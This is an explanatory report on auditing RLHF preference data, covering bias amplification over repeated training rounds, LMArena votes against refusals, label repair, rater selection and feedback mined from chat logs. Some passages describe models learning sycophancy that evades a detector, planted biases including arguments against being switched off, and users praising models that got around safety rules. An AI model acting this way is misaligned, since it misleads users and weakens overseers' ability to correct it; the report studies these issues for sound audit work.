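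Missed cases are more dangerous than these percentages suggest, because training will favour whatever the detector misses. Suppose that in the muscle example the model agrees openly in 24 per cent of its answers and indirectly in another 6 per cent, for instance by writing an exercise plan that assumes the claim is true. Suppose also that the detector recognises only open agreement. At strength 4, a penalty of 0.40 keeps open agreement at 24 per cent, so the detector shows no change, but indirect agreement rises from 6 to 29 per cent and total agreement from 30 to 53 per cent. The developer should have people read a sample of answers after training, or use a second detector that played no part in the reward.

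### What happens over repeated rounds

Companies often repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) calls iterated RLHF. In each round, the model influences its own training data, because people can only choose between answers it wrote.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how a bias can grow this way even if raters dislike it. They trained a small model so that, on certain prompts, its good answers repeatedly used the word "AI" and its bad answers did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer was biased, and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one was. Human raters produced a similar imbalance. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19 to nearly 100 per cent in one round of reinforcement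 learning. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20 to 60 per cent.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. The bias grew because it was correlated with quality, and votes don't record why an answer was chosen. Best-of-N selection also amplified other biases that the team attached to good answers, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and arguments against switching the model off. Mixing only 5 per cent of such biased pairs into an ordinary dataset produced a similar effect.

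A tilt test therefore needs answers that the model wrote without special instructions, as well as matched pairs, which are alike except for the behaviour in question. Matched pairs remove differences in style, but they show only whether the reward model favours the behaviour itself. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models from other developers on such pairs, and all four usually scored the answer without "AI" higher. Yet when these reward models selected among the biased model's own answers, the bias still increased, because the biased answers were better in other ways.

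The team then ran five rounds. In each, they added preferences on answers from the previous round's best model, trained a new reward model on all the data, and optimized the original model again. Pairs in which both answers were biased rose from 3 per cent of the dataset to 65 per cent. Biased answers rose from about 24 per cent of all answers in the first round to 73 per cent in the fifth.

In the fourth and fifth rounds the bias grew more slowly during training, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly. Amplification slowed because a vote between two biased answers gives the reward model no information about the bias. An auditor who looks only at mixed pairs, where one answer is biased and the other isn't, would find fewer of them each round and might conclude that the data were improving. The theorem has the same limitation. If every answer shows a behaviour, p × (1 − p)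 is zero and the test correctly predicts no further growth, but it doesn't reveal that the behaviour is already universal. The auditor therefore has to record how common the behaviour is as well as the tilt.

Whether a trait grows over many rounds also depends on which model each round starts from. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave small models exaggerated traits, such as superstitious optimism, then simulated users who always preferred the latest model's answers to the original model's. The traits could grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each round of direct preference optimization continued from the previous model, but they mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. These preference experiments did not include sycophancy, and real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme.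 Restarting also does not protect against a bias that can spread in one round, as Hahm and colleagues found.

Small increases can add up when a company keeps training the same model. Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time at first, and in each round the strength of optimization times the tilt is 0.1. The first round raises agreement to 32 per cent, which might pass a release test. After ten rounds it is 54 per cent. The company should repeat the test in every round with fresh answers, and compare the rate of agreement with the rates for both the previous model and the original.

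Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their model. Whether and how often such links arise in ordinary training is an open question.

### Harms without a detector

The theorem applies to any behaviour that can be scored in an answer, so in practice it covers only the behaviours for which a detector exists. Praise needs its own detector, because a model can flatter a user who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example in which a user correctly states that 18 − 12 = 6, and the model calls this a truly insightful question before confirming the answer.

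Researchers have proposed detectors for some suspected harms but have not shown that they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work under prolonged stress may come to reward different answers. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out. They describe intense emotional validation before any advice as a possible sign of this in a model's answers. They have not yet validated the features they would use to measure it, so a tilt calculated from those features could not be interpreted.

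Other harms appear only across many replies. A user may gradually stop asking friends for advice because a chatbot is always available, even if each of its replies is reasonable. Testing a reward for this requires a definition of what in a reply contributes to the dependence, and nobody has established one. The same kind of definition is missing for false beliefs that a user acquires from many small omissions, when no individual reply contains an error.

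Auditors also lack a detector when nobody has thought of the behaviour, as with the goblins in OpenAI's models. Hahm and colleagues tried a method that does not require the behaviour to be defined first. For each prompt, they sampled 512 answers and checked whether the model's internal representations of them formed separate groups with different rewards. The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the one that triggered the bias. But fewer than half of the flagged prompts contained that phrase, and the method missed 44 per cent of the prompts that contained it. At that accuracy, it can help auditors decide where to look, but someone still has to read the answers to find out what the high-scoring group has in common.

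## What LMArena votes reward, and whose votes they are

An auditor can look for behaviours that nobody has thought to test for by comparing the answers people chose with those they rejected and noting differences that recur. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this and applies it to seven public datasets, one of which contains LMArena votes.

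Visitors to LMArena vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site, formerly Chatbot Arena, has been called Arena since January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the site's ranking with 1,527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, and only two points separated seventh place from tenth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

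The votes also serve as training data. LMArena says in its leaderboard policy that it shares users' preferences and a million of their prompts to support research and model improvement. It also tells visitors on its website that it may share their conversations with model providers for private evaluations. Even if nobody rigs the votes, a model trained on them will learn whatever visitors tend to reward.

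### From votes to readable features

Movva and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. They then subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret it because its 1,536 numbers have no individual meaning.

To make the differences readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises its input as a list of features and then reconstructs the input from that list. Only a few features can be non-zero at a time, so each tends to represent one recurring difference, such as emoji in one answer and none in the other. The team used 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for any pair. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.

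GPT-5 then read five pairs with high values of each feature and named the feature. To check each name, a second model marked which answer fitted the name better in 300 other pairs. The team kept a name only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values.

The last step connects the features to the votes. For each feature, the team fitted the formula

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

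where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting the formula to the votes determines α, β and γ. A positive β means that people tend to choose answers with the feature. Without the length term, a feature that is common in long answers could get the credit for a general preference for length.

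Movva and colleagues report each effect as a difference in win rate. They compare how often the first answer wins when it has the feature with how often it wins when the second answer has it, at equal length. If answers that refuse win 34.5 per cent of their comparisons, the answers they are compared with win 65.5 per cent, and the effect of refusing is 34.5 − 65.5 = −31 points.

### What the voters preferred

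Refusing had an effect of −31 points on LMArena, the largest of any feature there. The table compares this with effects in three other datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains choices by paid workers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk with 21 models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the answers.

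| Dataset | What the answer does | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
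| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusal and found models that had properly refused toxic requests losing to models that complied. Voters also preferred sexual content when neither model refused, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain their votes.

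HH-RLHF's paid workers, by contrast, preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. The difference may arise because users have a greater stake in the answer, but the two groups also saw different prompts and had different instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from being a user.

The datasets also differ on style. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Visitors to LMArena liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often train on several such datasets together. The conflicting preferences may then cancel out, or the largest dataset may determine the model's behaviour without anyone deciding that it should.

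The choices of HH-RLHF's workers are not a safe substitute for LMArena's votes, even though the workers liked refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an external audit of the dataset, found gaps in its coverage, flaws in how it conceives of harm, and poor-quality records. Models trained on it also behaved differently on safety depending on the demographic group. The workers disliked uncertainty, perhaps because they wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model can learn from their choices never to admit doubt.

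Some proposed checks would miss all of this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compares preference datasets by size, label noise and information content. A large dataset in which users consistently vote against proper refusals could do well on all three measures.

### How much of the voting the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how well their features predict votes using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Because people's choices are noisy, they compared the features with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The team calculated that the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

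This average combines datasets with very different results. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features cover nearly everything the reward model could learn. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features miss most of what the reward model learned, and an auditor can't assume the feature list is complete.

The team also checked the features against written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. The method never used these explanations. A language model judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4 per cent of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers then rated 47 features that predicted votes. They found all of them clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

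An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model read individual pairs and propose the principles behind the choices. Of its top 50 principles across five datasets, 28 predicted votes significantly, compared with 43 of the top 50 features. It did not find the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena, but it found some broader principles that the features did not cover, so an auditor could use both.

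Neither result extends to factual accuracy. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. An auditor needs to check the facts separately to find out whether users reward false claims.

### Preferences that a dataset cannot measure

A vote can reveal a preference for a trait only if the two answers differ in that trait. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss and would like religious comfort. If both answers are secular, their vote will show only which secular answer they preferred. An auditor who finds no preference for religious answers should therefore check whether the dataset contains any religious answers. The first two steps of the method, finding the features and naming them, use no votes, so a company can run this check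 before it collects any.

Similar answers are common. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, only 15 per cent of a model's sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised economic or physical security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

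They then tried to train models towards each of these values. Models trained on ordinary answer sets beat the original at expressing the chosen value only about as often as chance. Models trained on the more diverse sets won around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Ordinary sets failed even when the answers came from 21 different models, as they do in PRISM. LMArena also pairs answers from different models, but this probably doesn't solve the problem there either.

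Asking a model for diverse answers can also produce misleading votes. Community Alignment used this technique, and its annotators strongly disliked answers that emphasised sustainability. The examples suggest that these answers strayed from the question. Someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, for instance, was told to rent or buy second-hand clothes for the sake of the planet. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to give lower scores to any answer that emphasises sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

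### Reversing the votes for unsafe answers

After finding the votes against refusals, Movva and colleagues tried to correct them. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest values for refusal and swapped the labels so that the refusal became the preferred answer. They then trained a small reward model on the changed data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

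Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, an increase of 37 percentage points that the paper's abstract gives as "+37%". Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the original votes had taught the reward model to choose unsafe answers far more often than chance. The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Accuracy in other areas, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

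The same change rearranged the ranking. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A lead of 112 points means winning about 66 per cent of comparisons instead of half. Current models may differ less in how often they refuse than these older ones did. But in November 2026 only 39 points separated first place from 22nd, so even a much smaller correction could change the order.

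The evidence for the repair has three weaknesses. One is that the features correlate with votes but may not cause them. Visitors who vote against a refusal might object to its moralising tone rather than the refusal itself. Kirk and colleagues found that outright refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" both lowered PRISM ratings, but refusals lowered them more. An auditor can separate the effect of tone from the effect of refusing by writing a curt refusal, a polite one and a preachy one to the same request and comparing how each fares against an answer that complies. A model will learn from the correlation whatever its cause, so the votes need attention either way, but the cause determines whether the developer should change the labels or rewrite the refusals.

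The second weakness is that some refusals should lose. In one published example, a user asked for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy and only hinted at what had happened. The other refused because the story implied harmful acts, and the user voted against the refusal. Swapping that label teaches a reward model to prefer refusing macabre fiction.

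The method cannot directly tell such cases apart, because it embeds only the answers, not the prompts. The refusal feature was also active in 16 per cent of pairs, although a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 per cent, so the feature evidently responds to milder reluctance too. Before changing any label, someone should check that the request was harmful. The developer should also test the repaired reward model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

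Finally, a swapped label is no longer evidence about users, because it records a visitor as preferring a refusal they voted against. The developer may have good reasons to overrule the visitor, but the dataset's documentation should identify the swap as the developer's judgement. A separate safety score, like the one Meta used alongside its heart reactions, would achieve the same purpose without changing the votes.

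### Removing votes or reversing them

Removing doubtful votes is a less drastic repair than reversing them. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs each contain a refusal and a harmful answer, and users chose the harmful answer in 650. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward for refusals is ln(350/650) = −0.62 relative to harmful answers. If the developer removes 300 of the votes for harmful answers, each side has 350 and the reward favours neither. If the developer reverses those 300 votes instead, refusals have 650 votes to 350, and the reward favours them by 0.62, as strongly as it had favoured harmful answers.

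*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then scored the trained models' answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The most consistent method used six public reward models to judge each pair and treated a label as doubtful if more than half of them disagreed with it. The table shows the average scores (higher is better).

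| Dataset | No cleaning | Doubtful pairs removed | Doubtful labels reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing doubtful pairs worked better than reversing their labels on all four datasets with this method, and usually with the others. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the doubtful pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer could be good, so reversing the label could not help. In other pairs the original label had been right, and reversing it introduced an error.

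Several judges also worked better than one. When both answers were harmful, a single judge (GPT-4o) still had to pick a winner, and about half the time its choice matched the existing label, so the pair was kept. Six judges tended to split on these pairs, which made removal more likely.

These results are compatible with the successful reversal on LMArena. Movva and colleagues selected only pairs in which one answer refused and the other usually did something harmful, so the opposite label was often the one a developer would want. Yeh and Li looked for labels that were doubtful for any reason. They did not test LMArena's votes, and Movva and colleagues report no test of removal, so it is unknown whether removing or reversing labels would work better there.

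The benchmark's evaluation is also circular. Nobody knows which labels are truly wrong, so Yeh and Li judged the cleaning by how other models scored the result. Deleting every vote that conflicts with reward models' scores makes the data more consistent with those models, and another reward model may then score the result highly. Such cleaning could therefore remove unusual but sincere votes without lowering the score.

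### How the choice of raters changes the result

An auditor needs to know whose preferences the dataset represents before deciding that a vote is an error. LMArena's visitors choose to take part, and Kirk and colleagues say such datasets come from narrow communities focused on coding and similar tasks. Datasets from recruited raters also vary widely.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
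| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Data separated by rater | No | Yes | Yes |

Raters in HH-RLHF contributed almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's habits could influence the whole dataset. The published data doesn't show which rater made each comparison, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened.

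PRISM's participants filled in a survey about themselves before rating any answers, so Kirk and colleagues could compare groups. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, but the subjects, the people and their reasons for taking part all differed between the two, and any of these differences could explain the result.

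The team then simulated the effect of drawing raters from a single group. They took 100 people from the group, let them select the model they rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. When only American men chose, the result was worse for the American sample as a whole than when 100 representative people chose. When only white Americans chose, the average for the whole sample was slightly better, so a company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though people who were not white were worse off.

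No selection of raters could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice only 45 per cent of the time when they compared it with a few others.

In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found statistically significant differences between groups in several preferences. People in different countries differed in how much they favoured cautious choices that respect authority, and people with different politics differed in how they judged answers with cultural or spiritual reflections. With this many comparisons, even a small difference can be significant, and the published table does not give the sizes of the differences. The analysis also used only English conversations, so the annotators it compared from countries such as Brazil or Italy may not be typical of those countries.

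People within a group can differ more than the groups differ from each other. Pooled votes in Community Alignment strongly favour lists over paragraphs, yet the team estimates that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs. The survey of 15,000 people in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also found substantial numbers of people with traditional preferences and with secular preferences in every country. Reporting one figure per country can therefore hide most of the disagreement.

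### Comparing the raters with the intended users

An auditor who knows which groups cast the votes can compare each group's share of the votes with its share of the people the model is meant to serve. For example, a company might want to train a chatbot for the general public on votes from a site popular with programmers.

| | Share of votes | Share of intended users | Prefer the formatted answer |
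| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 70% | 45% |

In the raw votes, formatted answers win 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 65 per cent of the time. The company can correct for the mismatch between voters and intended users by weighting each vote by its group's share of intended users divided by its share of votes. Each programmer's vote then has a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and every other vote a weight of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, and the win rate falls to 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5 per cent.

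Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few votes now count for a lot. The usual approximation for the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative is

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 votes this gives 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390.

The weighted average is also misleading on its own, because it favours formatted answers even though 70 per cent of the intended users belong to a group that appears to prefer plain ones. The auditor should report each group's result with its margin of error. With 200 votes from the larger group, the margin is about seven points either way, so the true share who prefer formatted answers could be from 38 to 52 per cent. The company would need about 1,000 votes from this group to be reasonably confident that the group prefers plain answers.

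Groups also ask about different things. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, so an apparent difference between age groups might come from the difference in topics. The auditor should compare groups on the same prompts where possible. Kirk and colleagues found one set of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven non-religious participants, and the participants' preferences still differed.

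Weighting votes to match a product's intended users requires information about the voters, which anonymous votes lack. A company can ask a random sample of voters to fill in a short survey, but some will decline. It can also show response pairs from the dataset to a panel that matches the intended users and compare the panel's choices with the original votes. If the two differ, the reason could be that the panel members are different kinds of people from the voters, or that they didn't write the prompts. Weighting can't represent groups that cast no votes, or people who use a product but never give feedback.

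### Whether a vote is a stable preference

All of these corrections assume that people have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by looking for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant saw "Hello" answered with an offer of help three times and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100.

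PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people judged how harmful various prompts were. Among prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute many of these differences to people who had no opinion or formed one on the spot from whatever caught their attention. The repeated ratings show that the differences exist, but the team assigned the reasons itself, and there may be others. For example, PRISM's participants rated up to four answers at a time by moving a slider that showed no number, so the same greeting may have received a higher rating when the answers next to it were worse. The figures also do not carry over directly to LMArena, where people vote between two answers,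 because someone who uses a slider inconsistently may still choose the same answer every time in such a vote.

More worryingly, PluriHarms raters who were more consistent judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The link between consistency and harm ratings could be partly an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

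The stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect of influencing paid raters could also change ratings in one direction. Unlike Ghafouri and colleagues, they have collected no data. Their argument rests on a simple formula:

recorded preference = p + f × δ

Here p is the share of people who would normally choose an answer, f is the share of ratings made under stress, and δ is how much stress changes p. For illustration, if stress affects 20 per cent of ratings and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the recorded preference for that answer rises by three points. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from workers who screen harmful content, not from those who compare chatbot answers. A company with records of its raters' sessions could test for this effect by checking whether choices on similar prompts change as a session goes on or after a run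 of distressing material.

A company can measure the stability of its own users' votes by showing some of them an earlier pair again a week later, with the two answers in the opposite order. Suppose that a share s of users have a firm preference and always repeat their vote, while the rest choose at random each time. The expected share of repeated votes is

s + (1 − s) / 2

If 80 per cent of votes are the same the second time, s is 60 per cent. The company could then train one reward model on all votes and another that leaves out the kinds of prompt on which people seldom repeat their vote, and compare how well each predicts new votes that users later confirm. It should test the safety of both models separately, because someone who votes against a proper refusal may vote the same way again.

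## Reading feedback from WildChat and LMSYS conversation logs

Most users never rate an answer, but many write another message, which can show what they thought of the answer. Researchers have mostly looked for such feedback in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between 25 models and visitors to LMArena, who often come to test chatbots. WildChat contains conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and its requests are closer to everyday work.

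### What users write next

For their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled feedback by hand in the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one exchange. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

| What the user does | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for a clarification the answer should have contained | 24 |
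| Points out an error and says how to fix it | 18 |
| Points out an error without saying how to fix it | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the chatbot | 9 |

Negative feedback is far more common than praise, probably because a correction can get the user a better answer and a thank-you can't.

Other studies report very different rates because they count different things. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4o to search WildChat for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. They found dissatisfaction in about 9 per cent of conversations with more than one exchange and satisfaction in about 4 per cent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations in full and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They count a request like "Could you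 label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first answer was incomplete, though another reader might see it as the next step of the task.

Users still give more feedback in their messages than through rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 per cent of turns, while a language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8 per cent. Negative sentiment was about seven times as common as positive.

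### How well models detect it

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers use a language model to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, descriptions of their five types of feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, it flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the human labels. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were feedback, was 43 per cent. Its recall, the share of real feedback that it found, was 57 per cent (58 of 101). It assigned the right type to only 38 of the 58 matches.

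Some of the false alarms are debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked and then whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral classed this as a request for clarification, while the human labeller classed it as a new question. Filtering by confidence did not help, because Mixtral gave over 96 per cent of its findings the highest confidence score.

Feedback is harder to detect in long conversations. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message after the first in complete conversations. The model found 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. It was right about whether a message contained feedback 42 per cent of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 67 per cent of the time, because about two thirds of the messages contained feedback.

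GPT-4o did better on WildChat. Shi and colleagues measured its agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the experts' agreement with each other.

All these tests compare the model with another outside reader, who may also misjudge what the user felt. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (*Beyond Fluent Responses*, 2026) instead used a dataset in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 English messages, 17.8 per cent followed such an answer. The team scored each detector by its average precision as it flagged more messages, so random guessing would score about 17.8. GPT-5.1 scored about 26, and the best detector, a small model trained for the task, scored 33.

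Some of these messages contain almost no sign of dissatisfaction. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", though they had marked the answer in between as dissatisfying. A better detector might pick up the repetition, but no detector can detect dissatisfaction that the user never expressed in the conversation.

The signs may also differ between languages. Several detectors improved in English when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, but there was no clear benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. One Japanese user corrected the chatbot about which television programme they meant, but did not mark its answer as dissatisfying. The samples were tiny (six conversations in Spanish), so chance could explain the differences, but a company can't assume that a detector tested in English works in other languages.

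Pasted text causes another kind of error. At Google, the sentiment model often labelled pasted error messages as user anger. Nam and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to extract the text the developer had written, and classified only that. The final labels matched human labels 75 per cent of the time in a sample with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative messages.

### Early attempts to train on it

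Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 cases of feedback from LMSYS and trained three small models on 8,448 answers that had drawn thanks or praise from users. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. But the original models had only been through pre-training, so almost any examples of good conversation could have helped. When the researchers trained one of the models on randomly chosen LMSYS answers instead, it won 75 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 78 per cent with the praised answers, so selecting for praise added only three points.

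Shi and colleagues also used the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted and write a new answer to match, with an added instruction to keep it safe. They then built preference pairs in which the new answer was preferred and the one that had drawn the complaint was rejected. Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent on a public benchmark. Training it on pairs that GPT-4o had written and judged without any users raised the rate to 32.5 per cent, so most of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model.

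The benefit of user feedback was clearer on requests from WildChat users whose conversations were not used in training. On these requests, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback won 45.5 per cent of comparisons with a version trained on the other pairs and lost 38.8 per cent. Its win rate rose to 50.8 per cent when GPT-4o judged the responses with a checklist of what the user wanted.

### Learning from the content of complaints

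Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve training data beyond the benefit of having a stronger model write the answers. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MTBench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are about five times as long on average.

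| Model and source of conversations | MTBench, request alone | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the content of the complaint improved results on the short questions in three of four cases and worsened them on the longer ones in all four. A simpler method also had mixed results. It promoted praised answers and suppressed criticised ones without using the content of the feedback. With LMSYS data, it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

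Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what users want, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Their training method could teach a model to guess in this way, because it trains the model to answer a user's first message with a response that includes what the user asked for in the second. If someone asks for a poem and then for a shorter one, the model learns to write short poems for people who only asked for a poem.

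The researchers also found that refusals made up less than 3 per cent of answers, whether users complained about them, praised them or did neither, so refusals can't explain most complaints. The quality of the requests may explain some. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures qualities such as specificity, LMSYS requests averaged 0.31 overall but 0.23 when the user went on to complain. In WildChat, requests that led to complaints were no worse than average.

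LMSYS requests that led to praise scored lowest, at 0.18. Many came from users who were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules and praised it for complying. In both collections, the requests before praise were also slightly more toxic than average. A company that trains on all praise would therefore reward some harmful answers.

### Whether users notice what models miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints help models improve their answers, but that automatic judges fail to recognise the improvement. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only inactive ones. For each error, a language model wrote a complaint that explained how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller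 Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, Gemini | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% |

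A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge should always have chosen that revision. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge did so in 55 per cent of these cases with planted errors and 34 per cent with real complaints.

The likely reason is that a model that can't find an error while revising often can't find it while judging either. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly in 88 per cent of cases where it could repair the error without the complaint, and in 72 per cent of cases where it needed the complaint.

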